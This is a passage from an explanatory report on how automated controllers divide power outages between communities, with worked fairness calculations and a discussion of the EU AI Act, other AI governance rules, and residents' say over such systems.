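The main national record of American outages comes from PowerOutage.us, a company that collects figures from utility websites. When a website fails or a utility doesn't have one, the data are missing. McBrien and colleagues' version for 2018 to 2020 covers 78 per cent of counties, and some of those lack data for up to 70 per cent of hours. In their simulation, when four-fifths of the counties lacked at least four-fifths of their data, the analysis underestimated the effect of outages on hospital admissions by 54 per cent on average.

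Gaps in outage data can disproportionately leave out rural communities. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, a study of 23 million older Americans, excluded counties missing more than half of their data, many of which were rural. The study found more hospital admissions after outages, but it provides little evidence about the excluded counties, where help may be furthest away. It also could not distinguish planned outages from unplanned ones. A utility can avoid the worst errors from missing data by recording a meter that isn't reporting as unknown until someone checks, rather than as a home with power.

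### Older wires in poorer districts

Suppose a new controller serves mainly poor districts, which have 40-year-old cables, while the comparison districts have new ones. If a hard winter damages old cables more, analysts will wrongly attribute the extra damage to the controller, because the two groups would not have followed parallel trends even without it. The remedy is to compare feeders of similar age, type and exposure to weather.

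*A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites survey evidence that lower-income households had almost twice as many outages as others. If old equipment explains the whole gap, the automated controller did not cause it, but those households still lose power more often. Analysts should therefore adjust for the age of the equipment when they estimate the controller's effect, and use the unadjusted figure when they describe what residents experience. A utility misleads residents if it uses the adjusted figure to tell them that there is no difference.

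### When the burden moves next door

Difference in differences also assumes that the controller leaves the comparison district alone. In a power shortage this is often false, because the grid has to shed the same amount of power somewhere. Suppose two districts each lose 4 hours a year, and a new controller in one of them shifts an hour of cuts to the other. The calculation gives

(3 − 4) − (5 − 4) = −2 hours

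so the controller appears to save each customer two hours. In fact one district gained an hour, the other lost one, and if they are the same size the total did not change. The analysis has counted the neighbours' loss as a second benefit.

A parallel street is also a poor comparison if traffic signals push drivers onto it. Engineers should instead divide places into those with the new controller, those close enough to receive what it displaces, and those too far away to be affected. They should compare each of the first two groups with the distant places, and report the effect on the nearby places separately. On a power grid, the distant places must be outside the area that shares the shortage, which may mean using a different utility or even a different state.

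## Dividing unavoidable outages between places

When a grid runs short of power, sparing one district means cutting off another. Grid companies usually decide how much power to cut, list the feeders they can switch off, exempt some, and rotate the outages among the rest.

### From a target to a street

In Texas, ERCOT decides how much demand must be cut. According to ERCOT's *Trending Topic Load Shed* (2024), each transmission operator's share of the cut equals its share of the previous year's peak demand. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Load Shed Protocols for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* (2022) lists the share of Oncor, the largest operator, as about 35 per cent. If ERCOT orders a cut of 10,000 MW, Oncor must cut about 3,500 MW.

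The operators, not ERCOT, choose which feeders lose power. Eight of the 19 operators have software that selects the feeders with a single click and then switches them off and on in turn. At most of the others, staff do at least part of this by selecting feeders one at a time.

Automatic relays use a separate list of feeders. They cut at least 5 per cent of each operator's demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, and 25 per cent by 58.5. Operators have to choose feeders that have predictable demand and are spread across their territory. This geographic spread is the closest thing to a fairness rule in the automatic scheme.

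Four kinds of demand normally stay out of the manual cuts:

- circuits with critical customers, such as hospitals, police stations and gas compressors
- feeders that the companies reserve for the automatic relays
- dense downtown networks, where several feeders supply the same buildings
- large industrial plants connected directly to the high-voltage grid.

At a winter peak of 75 GW, these exemptions would leave about 26 GW, or 35 per cent of demand, to share the cuts. The time each feeder spends without power is then

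share of time off = power to be cut / demand on the rotating feeders

A cut of 5 GW would switch each feeder off for 19 per cent of the time, or about half an hour in every two and a half hours. A cut of 20 GW would switch it off for 76 per cent of the time, with less than ten minutes of power between half-hour outages. Companies can't run such a fast rotation reliably, because switching takes time and a feeder draws a surge of power when it comes back on.

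This is roughly what went wrong in Texas in February 2021. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, reports in *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) that manual cuts by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, varied between 10 and 20 GW and lasted nearly three days. The American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding* reports that Austin's utility had planned to rotate outages by software, with power on for 15 minutes and off for 10. That schedule can cut only 40 per cent of the demand on the rotating feeders. Texas had no guideline on how long a feeder could stay off, and many customers lost power for days.

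### The hospital's neighbours

Suppose that a town centre uses 60 MW, a suburb 30 and a village 10, and that 20 of these 100 MW must go. If each place loses the same share, the cuts are 12, 6 and 2 MW. If the utility exempts the centre because it has a hospital, the suburb and the village must give up 20 of their 40 MW, so they lose half their supply. In general,

share cut from everyone else = power to be cut / (total demand − exempt demand)

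Nobody decided that the village should go without power half the time. It follows from where the hospital is.

Most of this extra burden is unnecessary for protecting the hospital. If the hospital uses 6 MW and has its own feeder, the utility can exempt it alone and spread the cuts over the other 94 MW. Everyone else then loses about 21 per cent, barely more than with no exemption. The centre's other 54 MW is what the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) calls "associated load", meaning customers who keep their power only because they share a circuit with a protected site.

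The British code limits this by normally protecting a site only if it has its own feeder or if protecting it keeps no more than a marginal amount of associated load connected. Other sites have to pay for a separate connection or install a generator. Most applicants must also explain why they cannot rely on backup generation, though the most critical sites, including major hospitals, may be excused. In Texas, by contrast, many companies reported that a high percentage of their feeders had at least a few critical customers.

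Exemptions can also be too generous because they ignore how long an outage will last. *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* (2022), from NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, argues that critical sites should not all have the same priority, since some can manage for several hours without harm. It also found that some operators had an unused reserve during the 2021 storm. Because so many other feeders were already off, those on the automatic relays made up as much as 60 per cent of these operators' remaining demand, when only 25 per cent was required.

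Texas now lets companies rotate outages among the surplus relay feeders. By the regulator's winter figures, this adds 3.7 GW to the pool, but in a 20 GW cut each feeder would still be off two-thirds of the time. The Texas Administrative Code addresses the size of the shortage by requiring a grid on which the worst expected cut stays below the amount that companies can safely rotate, with a 1 per cent tolerance.

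Britain has a more explicit rota. The code divides unprotected customers into 18 blocks of nearly equal demand and disconnects them for about three hours at a time. If a short emergency ends with block K, the next one starts with block L, even years later, so the same places don't always lose power first. But the rota needs notice, at least eight hours in the version for emergencies within a day. When NESO, Britain's grid operator, proposed that version, it explained that the existing rules for large cuts required disconnection too quickly to use the blocks or protect critical sites.

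### Adding a fairness limit

Engineers who want software to divide the cuts usually write the task as an optimisation. Let Dᵢ be the demand in area i, uᵢ the part of it that goes unserved, and wᵢ the cost of each unserved megawatt there. The program then has to

minimise Σ wᵢuᵢ

subject to 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ Dᵢ and the physical limits of the grid. Supply has to match the remaining demand plus losses, and generators, lines and voltages have to stay within their ratings. A hospital's feeder gets a high weight. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), a review of the field, places this approach at one extreme of the trade-off between efficiency and fairness, because it maximises total welfare however unevenly people share it.

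If the weights are equal and no line is near its limit, almost every way of cutting 20 MW from the three areas scores about the same, so trivial differences decide the result. Suppose the village is at the end of a long line that loses a little power as heat. Cutting a megawatt there saves slightly more power than cutting one in town, so the program blacks out the whole village before it cuts power anywhere else. It might then take the other 10 MW from the suburb.

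Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, prevent this with an extra constraint based on the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. They first calculate the share of its demand that each area loses, rᵢ = uᵢ/Dᵢ. The grid Gini coefficient compares every pair among the n areas and must stay below a limit β:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / [2n(n − 1) × average r] ≤ β

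G is 0 if every area loses the same share and 1 if a single area bears all the cuts. In the example, proportional cuts give 0, exempting the whole centre gives 0.5, and blacking out the village and a third of the suburb gives 0.75. G gives each area equal weight regardless of population, so the village counts as much as the centre.

Fang and colleagues tested the constraint on a standard 14-bus model grid (a bus is a connection point), with demand doubled to 518 MW. They disconnected the largest generator, which left 440 MW of capacity, so at least 78 MW of demand had to be cut. With a loose limit, the program concentrated the cuts on three buses, and one of them lost nearly all its power. Tightening β from 1 to 0.05 spread the cuts widely, but raised the total cost by 1.27 per cent and the total cut by 1.03 MW.

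That is a small sacrifice for a large change, but the result comes from one emergency on one small grid. Fairness requires cutting much more power where a bottleneck causes the shortage. Suppose the three areas have enough generation, but a damaged line can bring the village only 5 of its 10 MW. The village must lose half its supply whatever happens elsewhere. A strict Gini limit would then force the program to cut half of everyone's power, 50 MW in total, although the extra 45 MW would not help the village. A sensible limit therefore applies only to cuts that could be made somewhere else.

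New Orleans had a bottleneck of this kind in May 2025. Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) describes the city as lying in a "pocket" that is hard to supply when a transmission line is out of service. Bayham's *House Resolution No. 257* (2025), from the state legislature, lists about 100,000 customers in four parishes who lost power. Cutting off customers far from the city would not have relieved the lines into it, so the utility's operators, working in Mississippi, used models to choose among neighbourhoods inside the pocket.

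A simpler alternative is to cap the share of demand that each community can expect to lose. *Resilience-Oriented DG Siting and Sizing Considering Energy Equity Constraint* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach and chooses sites for local generators so that the grid can respect the caps. With a cap of 40 per cent and the town centre exempt, the suburb and village could lose only 16 MW. The planners would have to cover the other 4 MW by building generation or narrowing the exemption.

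### Equal service or more for the vulnerable

Losing the same share of power does more harm in some places than in others. *Restoring Power Fairly* (Mao, Mehrani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two aims, horizontal fairness (similar service for all places) and vertical fairness (more protection for places where an outage would do more harm). It covers repairs after a disaster, when the operator has to decide which lines to repair first and who gets the available power in the meantime.

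For horizontal fairness, the model takes the average share of demand served at each place over the day, yᵢ, and maximises

Σ yᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

(or the sum of the logarithms of yᵢ when α is 1). A larger α gives more weight to poorly served places. At the extreme, called max-min fairness, the model makes the worst-served place as well off as possible. For vertical fairness, the model multiplies each place's total unserved share by a vulnerability score and minimizes the largest result. It can also guarantee each place a chosen fraction of the service it would receive under the horizontal plan.

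Mao and colleagues used a standard 33-bus test grid over 24 hours, with six broken lines and ten repair workers. They assigned each bus a random vulnerability score from 1 to 5. The results therefore show how the model behaves and do not describe any real community.

| Plan | Extra cost | Reduction in energy served | Demand met at the worst-served place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | None | None | 29% |
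| Horizontal, extra cost limited to 25–50% | 8.6% | 1.0% | 42% |
| Max-min | 52.4% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Max-min and best vertical result together | 76.5% | 8.4% | 58% |

Under the cheapest plan, an area with little demand and no generation of its own went without power for 17 hours, because crews could reconnect more demand by working elsewhere. Under the max-min plan, crews repaired the area's line sooner, which shortened the outage to ten hours. The costs rise steeply because the model values lost power at $2,000 per megawatt-hour and supplied power at only $73. The limited-cost plan deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because it achieved nearly half of the possible improvement for the worst-served place at about a sixth of the extra cost.

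The last row shows that a plan can achieve both kinds of fairness at once. This was possible here partly because broken lines limit what any plan can do. No plan can help an isolated area until crews repair its line, so meeting the horizontal target takes less power and leaves more for vulnerable places. Mao and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model without such limits, a plan can meet both targets during a shortage only if every place has the same vulnerability score.

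The three areas show why. Suppose the town centre has a vulnerability score of 1, and the suburb and village each have 2. Horizontal fairness cuts 20 per cent everywhere. Vertical fairness makes the score multiplied by the share cut equal in all three places, which means cutting 25 per cent in the centre and 12.5 per cent in the other two:

| | Centre | Suburb | Village | Grid Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
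| Horizontal | 12 MW | 6 MW | 2 MW | 0 |
| Vertical | 15 MW | 3.75 MW | 1.25 MW | 0.25 |

Smaller cuts in the suburb and village mean larger cuts in the centre, so no plan can satisfy both aims. A Gini limit of 0.05 would even rule out the vertical plan, because the coefficient counts extra protection for vulnerable people as inequality. One compromise is a guaranteed minimum, such as 95 per cent of the supply each area would get under equal cuts. The centre could then lose up to 24 per cent of its supply, in which case the suburb and village would lose 14 per cent each.

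Both of Mao's measures depend only on total service over the day, so one ten-hour blackout scores the same as ten separate one-hour outages. To protect people whose medical devices run on batteries, a planner would also need to limit how long each outage lasts.

### Engineering alone, or an explicit standard?

After the 2021 storm, a spokesperson for Oncor told E&E News that the company had decided where to cut power based only on critical infrastructure and engineering considerations. There is a good case for this policy. Operators may have minutes to act, and they can check a list of hospitals much faster than they can compare hardship in two neighbourhoods. The Texas regulator also leaves the choice to the companies because they know their networks best. A utility may also reasonably object that it has no mandate to rank its customers by need.

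Tyson Slocum of the watchdog group Public Citizen replied that there were no explicit standards on equity or public safety for rolling blackouts, and that utilities could build protection for vulnerable communities into their procedures. Other critics complained that no rule required utilities to show whom they had cut off and why. Texas households that depended on medical devices could apply for critical status, which entitled them to advance notice of a disconnection but did not protect them from outages.

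Austin illustrates both positions. During the storm, photographs showed a lit downtown skyline beside a dark East Austin, a historically Black and Latino area. The city's utility explained that it could not switch off the downtown network without also cutting power to a medical centre and other critical buildings. This was a legitimate engineering reason, but it also meant that offices kept their power because of how engineers had wired the district long before.

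The critics are right that engineering seldom determines how to divide the cuts. Technical limits rule out some divisions, but in the three-area example a great many others work equally well, so a company that picks the most convenient one is still choosing who loses power. Time pressure does not remove that choice, since companies can write the list and program the software months beforehand. But the critics have not shown that ordered cuts caused the unequal outages in Texas, because the available studies could not separate the effects of those cuts from storm damage.

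Industrial exemptions are harder to judge. Davante Lewis, a Louisiana public service commissioner, pointed out after the New Orleans outage that industry uses 70 per cent of the state's power. A sudden loss of power at a refinery can be dangerous, which justifies keeping the refinery off a list for immediate disconnection. That danger is a weaker reason to spare it throughout an outage of several days, when it would have time to reduce its operations safely. Under Britain's code, protected sites are expected to cut their use to what their critical function requires.

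A more technical objection is that vulnerability scores are too crude to decide who loses power. They combine age, income, health and other factors into one number for a whole area, and the optimisation treats a score of 2 as twice as serious as 1. If the suburb and village scored 3 instead, the centre's cut would rise from 25 to 27 per cent and theirs would fall from 12.5 to 9, although nothing about the residents had changed. A person on a ventilator in the centre would also lose more power because their neighbours are healthy. *Fairly Wired* (2025) makes the related point that existing methods, which divide power between grid connection points, are often unfair to individual households.

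One reply is that leaving the scores out gives every place the same score, which is also a judgement, and probably a worse one where the differences are large. A bad index is still not acceptable, but a guaranteed minimum limits the damage it can do. In the example with the 95 per cent guarantee, the centre never loses more than 24 per cent, however wrong the scores are. Utilities can also use an area score only to divide the cuts between districts, and rely on medical registers, batteries and visits to protect individuals. The registers miss people too, as PG&E's did, so utilities should not assume that an unlisted household can manage without power.

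## Legal duties and the say of affected communities

Residents who think their feeder is on the wrong list will want to know what the law requires of the utility and whether anyone has to listen to them. The main law on AI systems in the European Union is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and those for infrastructure take effect on 2 December 2027.

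### What makes a controller high-risk

The Act applies only to systems that count as AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeats the Act's definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A relay that opens a breaker when the frequency drops below a threshold does not infer anything, so the relays that disconnected Spain's generators are almost certainly outside the Act. The same would be true of California's fast-trip settings if they were used in Europe.

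The system must also have a use listed in the Act, which for infrastructure means serving as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

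Suppose a water company trains a model to fill the town's tank when electricity is cheap. The model is meant to save money, so judged by its purpose alone it is not a safety component. If a bad forecast could leave the hospital without water, the model seems to count as one under the second half of the definition. But if a separate device always keeps a day's reserve in the tank, a bad forecast only raises the electricity bill. The classification can therefore depend on the equipment around the model as well as on the model itself.

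For a program to be high-risk under the draft guidelines, its operator must also be a "critical entity", a body that its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A program that is high-risk at a designated utility would therefore fall outside the category at a small, undesignated one, even though the small utility's customers may depend on it just as much.

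The Commission's page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. Software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but software that only analyses traffic is not. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not, because other equipment handles the core safety functions.

The forecasting example makes sense as long as that other equipment works independently. Another example, a program that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, is harder to defend. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the market, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, yet leaves the program out because it sees no direct link to the harm. The July definition refers to failures that endanger health and safety without using the word "direct", so a court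 might well read it more broadly.

### Two detectors of the same anomalies

The list for electricity includes two programs that are hard to tell apart, since both look for anomalies in data from a running grid and report to a person. The first is high-risk because it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. The second is not high-risk because an operator checks the anomalies it finds and its output may serve, for instance, as the basis for later improvements.

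The first reason is sound, because an engineer who studies last month's anomalies to plan next year's maintenance has time to notice a mistake, while an operator deciding whether to shut something down may not. The second reason conflicts with the draft's general principle. The European Commission explains there that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, because it does not change what the system is for.

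A system on the list can still be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The one limited role of human involvement is that the way people use the system can help to show this. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a grid does more than preparatory work.

The best way to reconcile the pair is to ignore the operator and look at the purpose. Advice for decisions about the grid's present state would then be high-risk, and analysis for later use would not. But a third example, a program that warns the control room of an impending outage so that operators can switch loads in time, doesn't fit this reading. The Commission does not count it as high-risk because it is one precaution among several and does not act by itself, and adds that a wrong warning creates no outage. That covers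 false alarms but not outages the program misses, which operators who rely on it may also overlook, as Skitka's students did.

The ambiguity matters because, under the supervision of national authorities, suppliers classify their own products by the intended purpose stated in their manuals and sales material. A supplier could describe the same detector as either "decision support for grid stability" or "insight for continuous improvement". The European Commission tries to limit this by disregarding a disclaimer that the rest of the marketing contradicts. It would also judge linked components together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, including AI agents that coordinate.

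These examples come from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, seven weeks before the regulation with the new definition was signed. The consultation ended on 23 July, according to a Commission page, and no final version had been reported by early December. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission plans to adopt one by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

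### What suppliers and operators must do

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Under Article 14, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies
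- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

This does not require a human in the loop. The measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and its context, so a learned controller that switches reactors in seconds could comply if an operator watches it and can return control to fixed logic. The Act requires a second person's confirmation only for one type of biometric identification. The last item on the list requires more than a stop command, because the system must also reach a safe state, and stopping the controller can leave a pump running against a closed valve.

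Article 14 does not specify how many faults the overseers must catch. Harmonised standards could supply such tests, and products that follow these technical documents are presumed to comply, but the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Communities have an interest in who writes the rest. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the transparency of that work with the Commission, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

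Article 26 sets out the operator's duties. A utility must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the input data it controls relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately.

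It must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits the purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be enough to investigate an accident, but it is far too short to show whether a controller has shifted outages from one district to another, so regulators should ask for longer.

Operators must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions "related to natural persons". That clearly covers decisions on loans and job applications, but it is doubtful whether it covers the choice of a feeder, which can be made without any information about the people connected to it.

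### Systems installed before December 2027

The duties for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready. AI built into regulated products, such as some machinery or vehicles, falls under separate provisions that apply later.

The duties do not apply to a system already in service on 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private utility that installs a learned controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14, while a city-owned utility that does the same might have less than three years to comply, if it counts as a public authority. It is unclear whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change.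 Retraining can change which district loses power, so there is a good argument that it should count when it alters the controller's choices.

### The assessment that infrastructure operators can skip

Article 27 is the part of the Act closest to local residents' concerns. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms those groups face. They must also describe the human oversight and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the authorities.

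The first paragraph of Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. The July regulation changed only the fourth and fifth paragraphs, which concern overlap with data protection assessments and a questionnaire template, and the exemption is still in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act.

As adopted in 2024, the Act also leaves infrastructure out of Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. Article 49 requires suppliers to register most listed systems in an EU database, but infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. Security is a stronger reason for keeping details of a grid controller out of a public database than for not assessing who would be harmed, because a utility can send an assessment to an authority in confidence.

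Other duties fill only part of the gap. The supplier must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but a supplier in another country does not know which feeder serves a dialysis clinic and which serves a row of warehouses. A utility that uses smart-meter data about households may need a data protection assessment, but that assessment concerns how the data is handled. A learned controller could respect every safety limit, use no personal data and still regularly cut off the same poor district, and the Act does not require anyone to check for that pattern in advance.

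Removing the exemption would not by itself give residents a say, because Article 27 requires operators to describe the affected groups but not to consult them. Any utility can voluntarily carry out the assessment and consult those groups.

### Rules outside the AI Act

Governments have taken different approaches to the same problem in four other instruments. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, governs the US government's own use of AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) includes a short section on AI-controlled infrastructure. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that is part of a federal directive on automated decisions. The fourth, environmental impact assessment, is much older and is not about AI. The table uses the EU's version.

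| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Are residents heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Suppliers and operators of high-risk AI | Oversight, monitoring, logs, incident reports | They can complain to an authority about a breach |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | For high-impact AI: tests and an impact assessment before use, monitoring, training, human oversight, a route of appeal | Agencies seek public feedback where appropriate |
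| Montana's act | Those who deploy AI that controls critical infrastructure | A risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework | No |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | A scored questionnaire, with stricter safeguards at higher scores | They can read the published result; consultation is encouraged |
| EU environmental impact assessment | Developers and authorities, for certain construction projects | A report on likely effects and reasonable alternatives before consent | Yes, with at least 30 days to comment and access to a court |

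The provisions of M-25-21 are the best suited to infrastructure. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it controls safety-critical functions of dams, electrical grids or traffic systems, and its requirements include an impact assessment and public feedback. But it binds only federal agencies, so it covers a dam owned by the Bureau of Reclamation but not one owned by a private power company. Officials can also waive individual requirements for a particular system if they give written reasons.

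Montana's law applies to private companies but requires little of them. The operator develops the policy after deploying the system, when it is mostly too late to choose a different design, and a plan written to meet federal requirements is enough. The rest of the act instead limits government restrictions on the private use of computing to those that are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A town that wanted its own hearings on a utility's AI might have to meet that test.

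Canada's questionnaire assigns each system an impact level from I to IV. If a department scores at least 80 per cent on the questions about safeguards, the tool deducts 15 per cent from the system's impact score. A system that scored 55 per cent of the maximum would then fall below 50 per cent, moving from level III, where a person must make the final decision, to level II, where the system may decide alone. Good safeguards can justify more autonomy, but the department assesses its own safeguards. Publishing the result at least lets outsiders challenge the answers. The tool would rarely apply to a power grid, since provinces regulate most electricity supply and opening a breaker is unlikely to count as an administrative decision about a client.

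Environmental assessment gives residents the strongest rights in the table, but those rights are tied to construction. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Brussels Airport, that renewing an airport's operating permit is not a "project" if no works alter the site. On that reasoning, a software update that changes who loses power can go ahead without consultation, even though a new substation can lead to months of it. American law also covers decisions by federal agencies, which is how Phoenix could challenge a change of flight paths.

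None of these five instruments would cover a private utility in Ohio that installed a load-shedding controller based on machine learning. State rules and national reliability standards would still apply, but they were not written for such controllers.

### Five kinds of say

Notice is the weakest form of participation because it gives people no influence over an automated system's settings. A utility cannot announce a fault in advance, but it can announce a change of settings and explain the likely effects on each area, so that people with an electric well pump or a ventilator can prepare.

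Access to local data comes next, and the other forms depend on it because people cannot object to a pattern they cannot see. A useful record would list every outage on a resident's feeder, with its length and whether a fault, a relay or an operator caused it, and give the average for the whole network. For a traffic program, the record would show the number of cars on each street before and after the program started.

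Consultation on settings works best when people have real options with numbers attached. A utility might offer half-hour cuts several times a day or a single three-hour cut, and show who would find each one worse. Residents also know things that the engineers do not, such as which homes depend on wells. PG&E could not identify those homes. Some evidence suggests that public involvement improves decisions. *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Thomas Beierle, 2002) reviewed 239 American cases of public involvement in environmental decisions and found that most of them improved on the status quo and added information or ideas. The more intensive processes tended to do better. The cases came from published accounts, which may favour successes.

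A complaint process helps once the controller is running. It needs a deadline for replies and someone who has access to the logs and the authority to change a setting. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority that an operator has broken the Act. A resident whose feeder is always the first to be disconnected may have no grounds for such a complaint, because no rule forbids it.

The last form is the power to demand a change. A regulator could, for example, require a utility to propose a remedy within 60 days if a circuit has more than five outages in a season. If the residents reject the remedy, the regulator would decide. Camp Evers 2105, the Californian circuit with 19 outages in four months, would have passed that threshold within weeks.

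Sherry Arnstein, who worked on American urban programmes, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that informing and consulting people is tokenism if those in power remain free to ignore them. The first three forms carry this risk. But full local control, at the top of Arnstein's ladder, would not work for load shedding, because every district would vote to exempt itself and the cuts would fall on whichever voted last. Residents should be able to make the utility reopen the rule and justify it again with the other districts present, but not to remove themselves from the list unilaterally.

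### Car horns at four in the morning

In the summer of 2024, Waymo began parking its driverless taxis in a lot among apartment buildings in San Francisco. The cars honked at each other as they manoeuvred for spaces, sometimes at four in the morning. Neighbours complained, and one of them, Sophia Tung, livestreamed the lot. Waymo explained that it had recently programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, which prevents minor collisions in traffic. Within weeks it changed the software to stop them honking in the lot, as The Verge and local television reported.

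The software worked as its designers intended, but they had not expected the result there, and the residents were the ones who noticed. They had no legal power over the software and got their way through complaints and publicity.

This was an easy case because the harm was audible, its source was obvious, the remedy was cheap and nobody else was worse off for it. A feeder's position on a relay list has none of these features. Where a change would leave someone else worse off, residents usually need more than publicity. Phoenix residents needed a lawsuit and more than three years to have their flight paths moved back. The two cases show that people can change how an automated system behaves, but not how often they succeed, because complaints that achieve nothing seldom make the news.

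### Cost, delay, security and unrepresentative voices

Utilities object first to the cost. Suppose surveys, meetings and published data cost €200,000 every three years. For a utility with 200,000 customers, that is about 33 cents per customer a year. A utility with 5,000 customers that spent only €50,000 over the same period would pay ten times as much per customer. Small utilities could share a regional process, or hold one only when a replay of past emergencies shows that a new controller would shift a large burden.

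Delay is more serious because it can lead to deaths. If California had required six months of hearings before PG&E could use its fast-trip settings, the lines would have gone through the 2021 fire season without them. In such cases a utility should be able to act first, but the permission can expire after, say, 90 days unless the utility has published the local effects and heard the people affected. The argument from urgency does not apply to a relay list that has not changed in ten years.

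Publishing which feeders are exempt and why could help an attacker find hospitals, gas compressors and the weak points of the grid. Most of the information residents need is less sensitive. In Britain, network companies let households look up their block of the emergency rota by postcode, without publishing a map of the protected sites. Researchers or a residents' representative could examine the full list under a duty of confidence and publish only whether it follows the agreed rule.

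There is good evidence for the objection that public hearings attract an unrepresentative group. Einstein, Palmer and Glick, in *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), matched the minutes of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns with voter records. The people who spoke were older and more likely to be men, homeowners and long-standing residents than other voters, and most of them opposed new housing. A hearing on an outage rota could easily shift outages from a street of retired professionals to one where people work nights and speak little English.

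One remedy for unrepresentative hearings is to choose a panel by lot, pay its members for their time and provide interpreters. Another is to separate measurement from opinion. The utility's data can show who loses the most power regardless of who attends the hearing, and the hearing can cover what the data leave out and which rule to choose. People who benefit from a controller tend to stay silent, so the deciding body has to take them into account too.

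A process without public hearings favors large industrial customers, who already talk to the utility, often through dedicated staff, and know which feeder supplies them. Even an imperfect hearing is probably more representative than private conversations between the utility and a refinery's staff.
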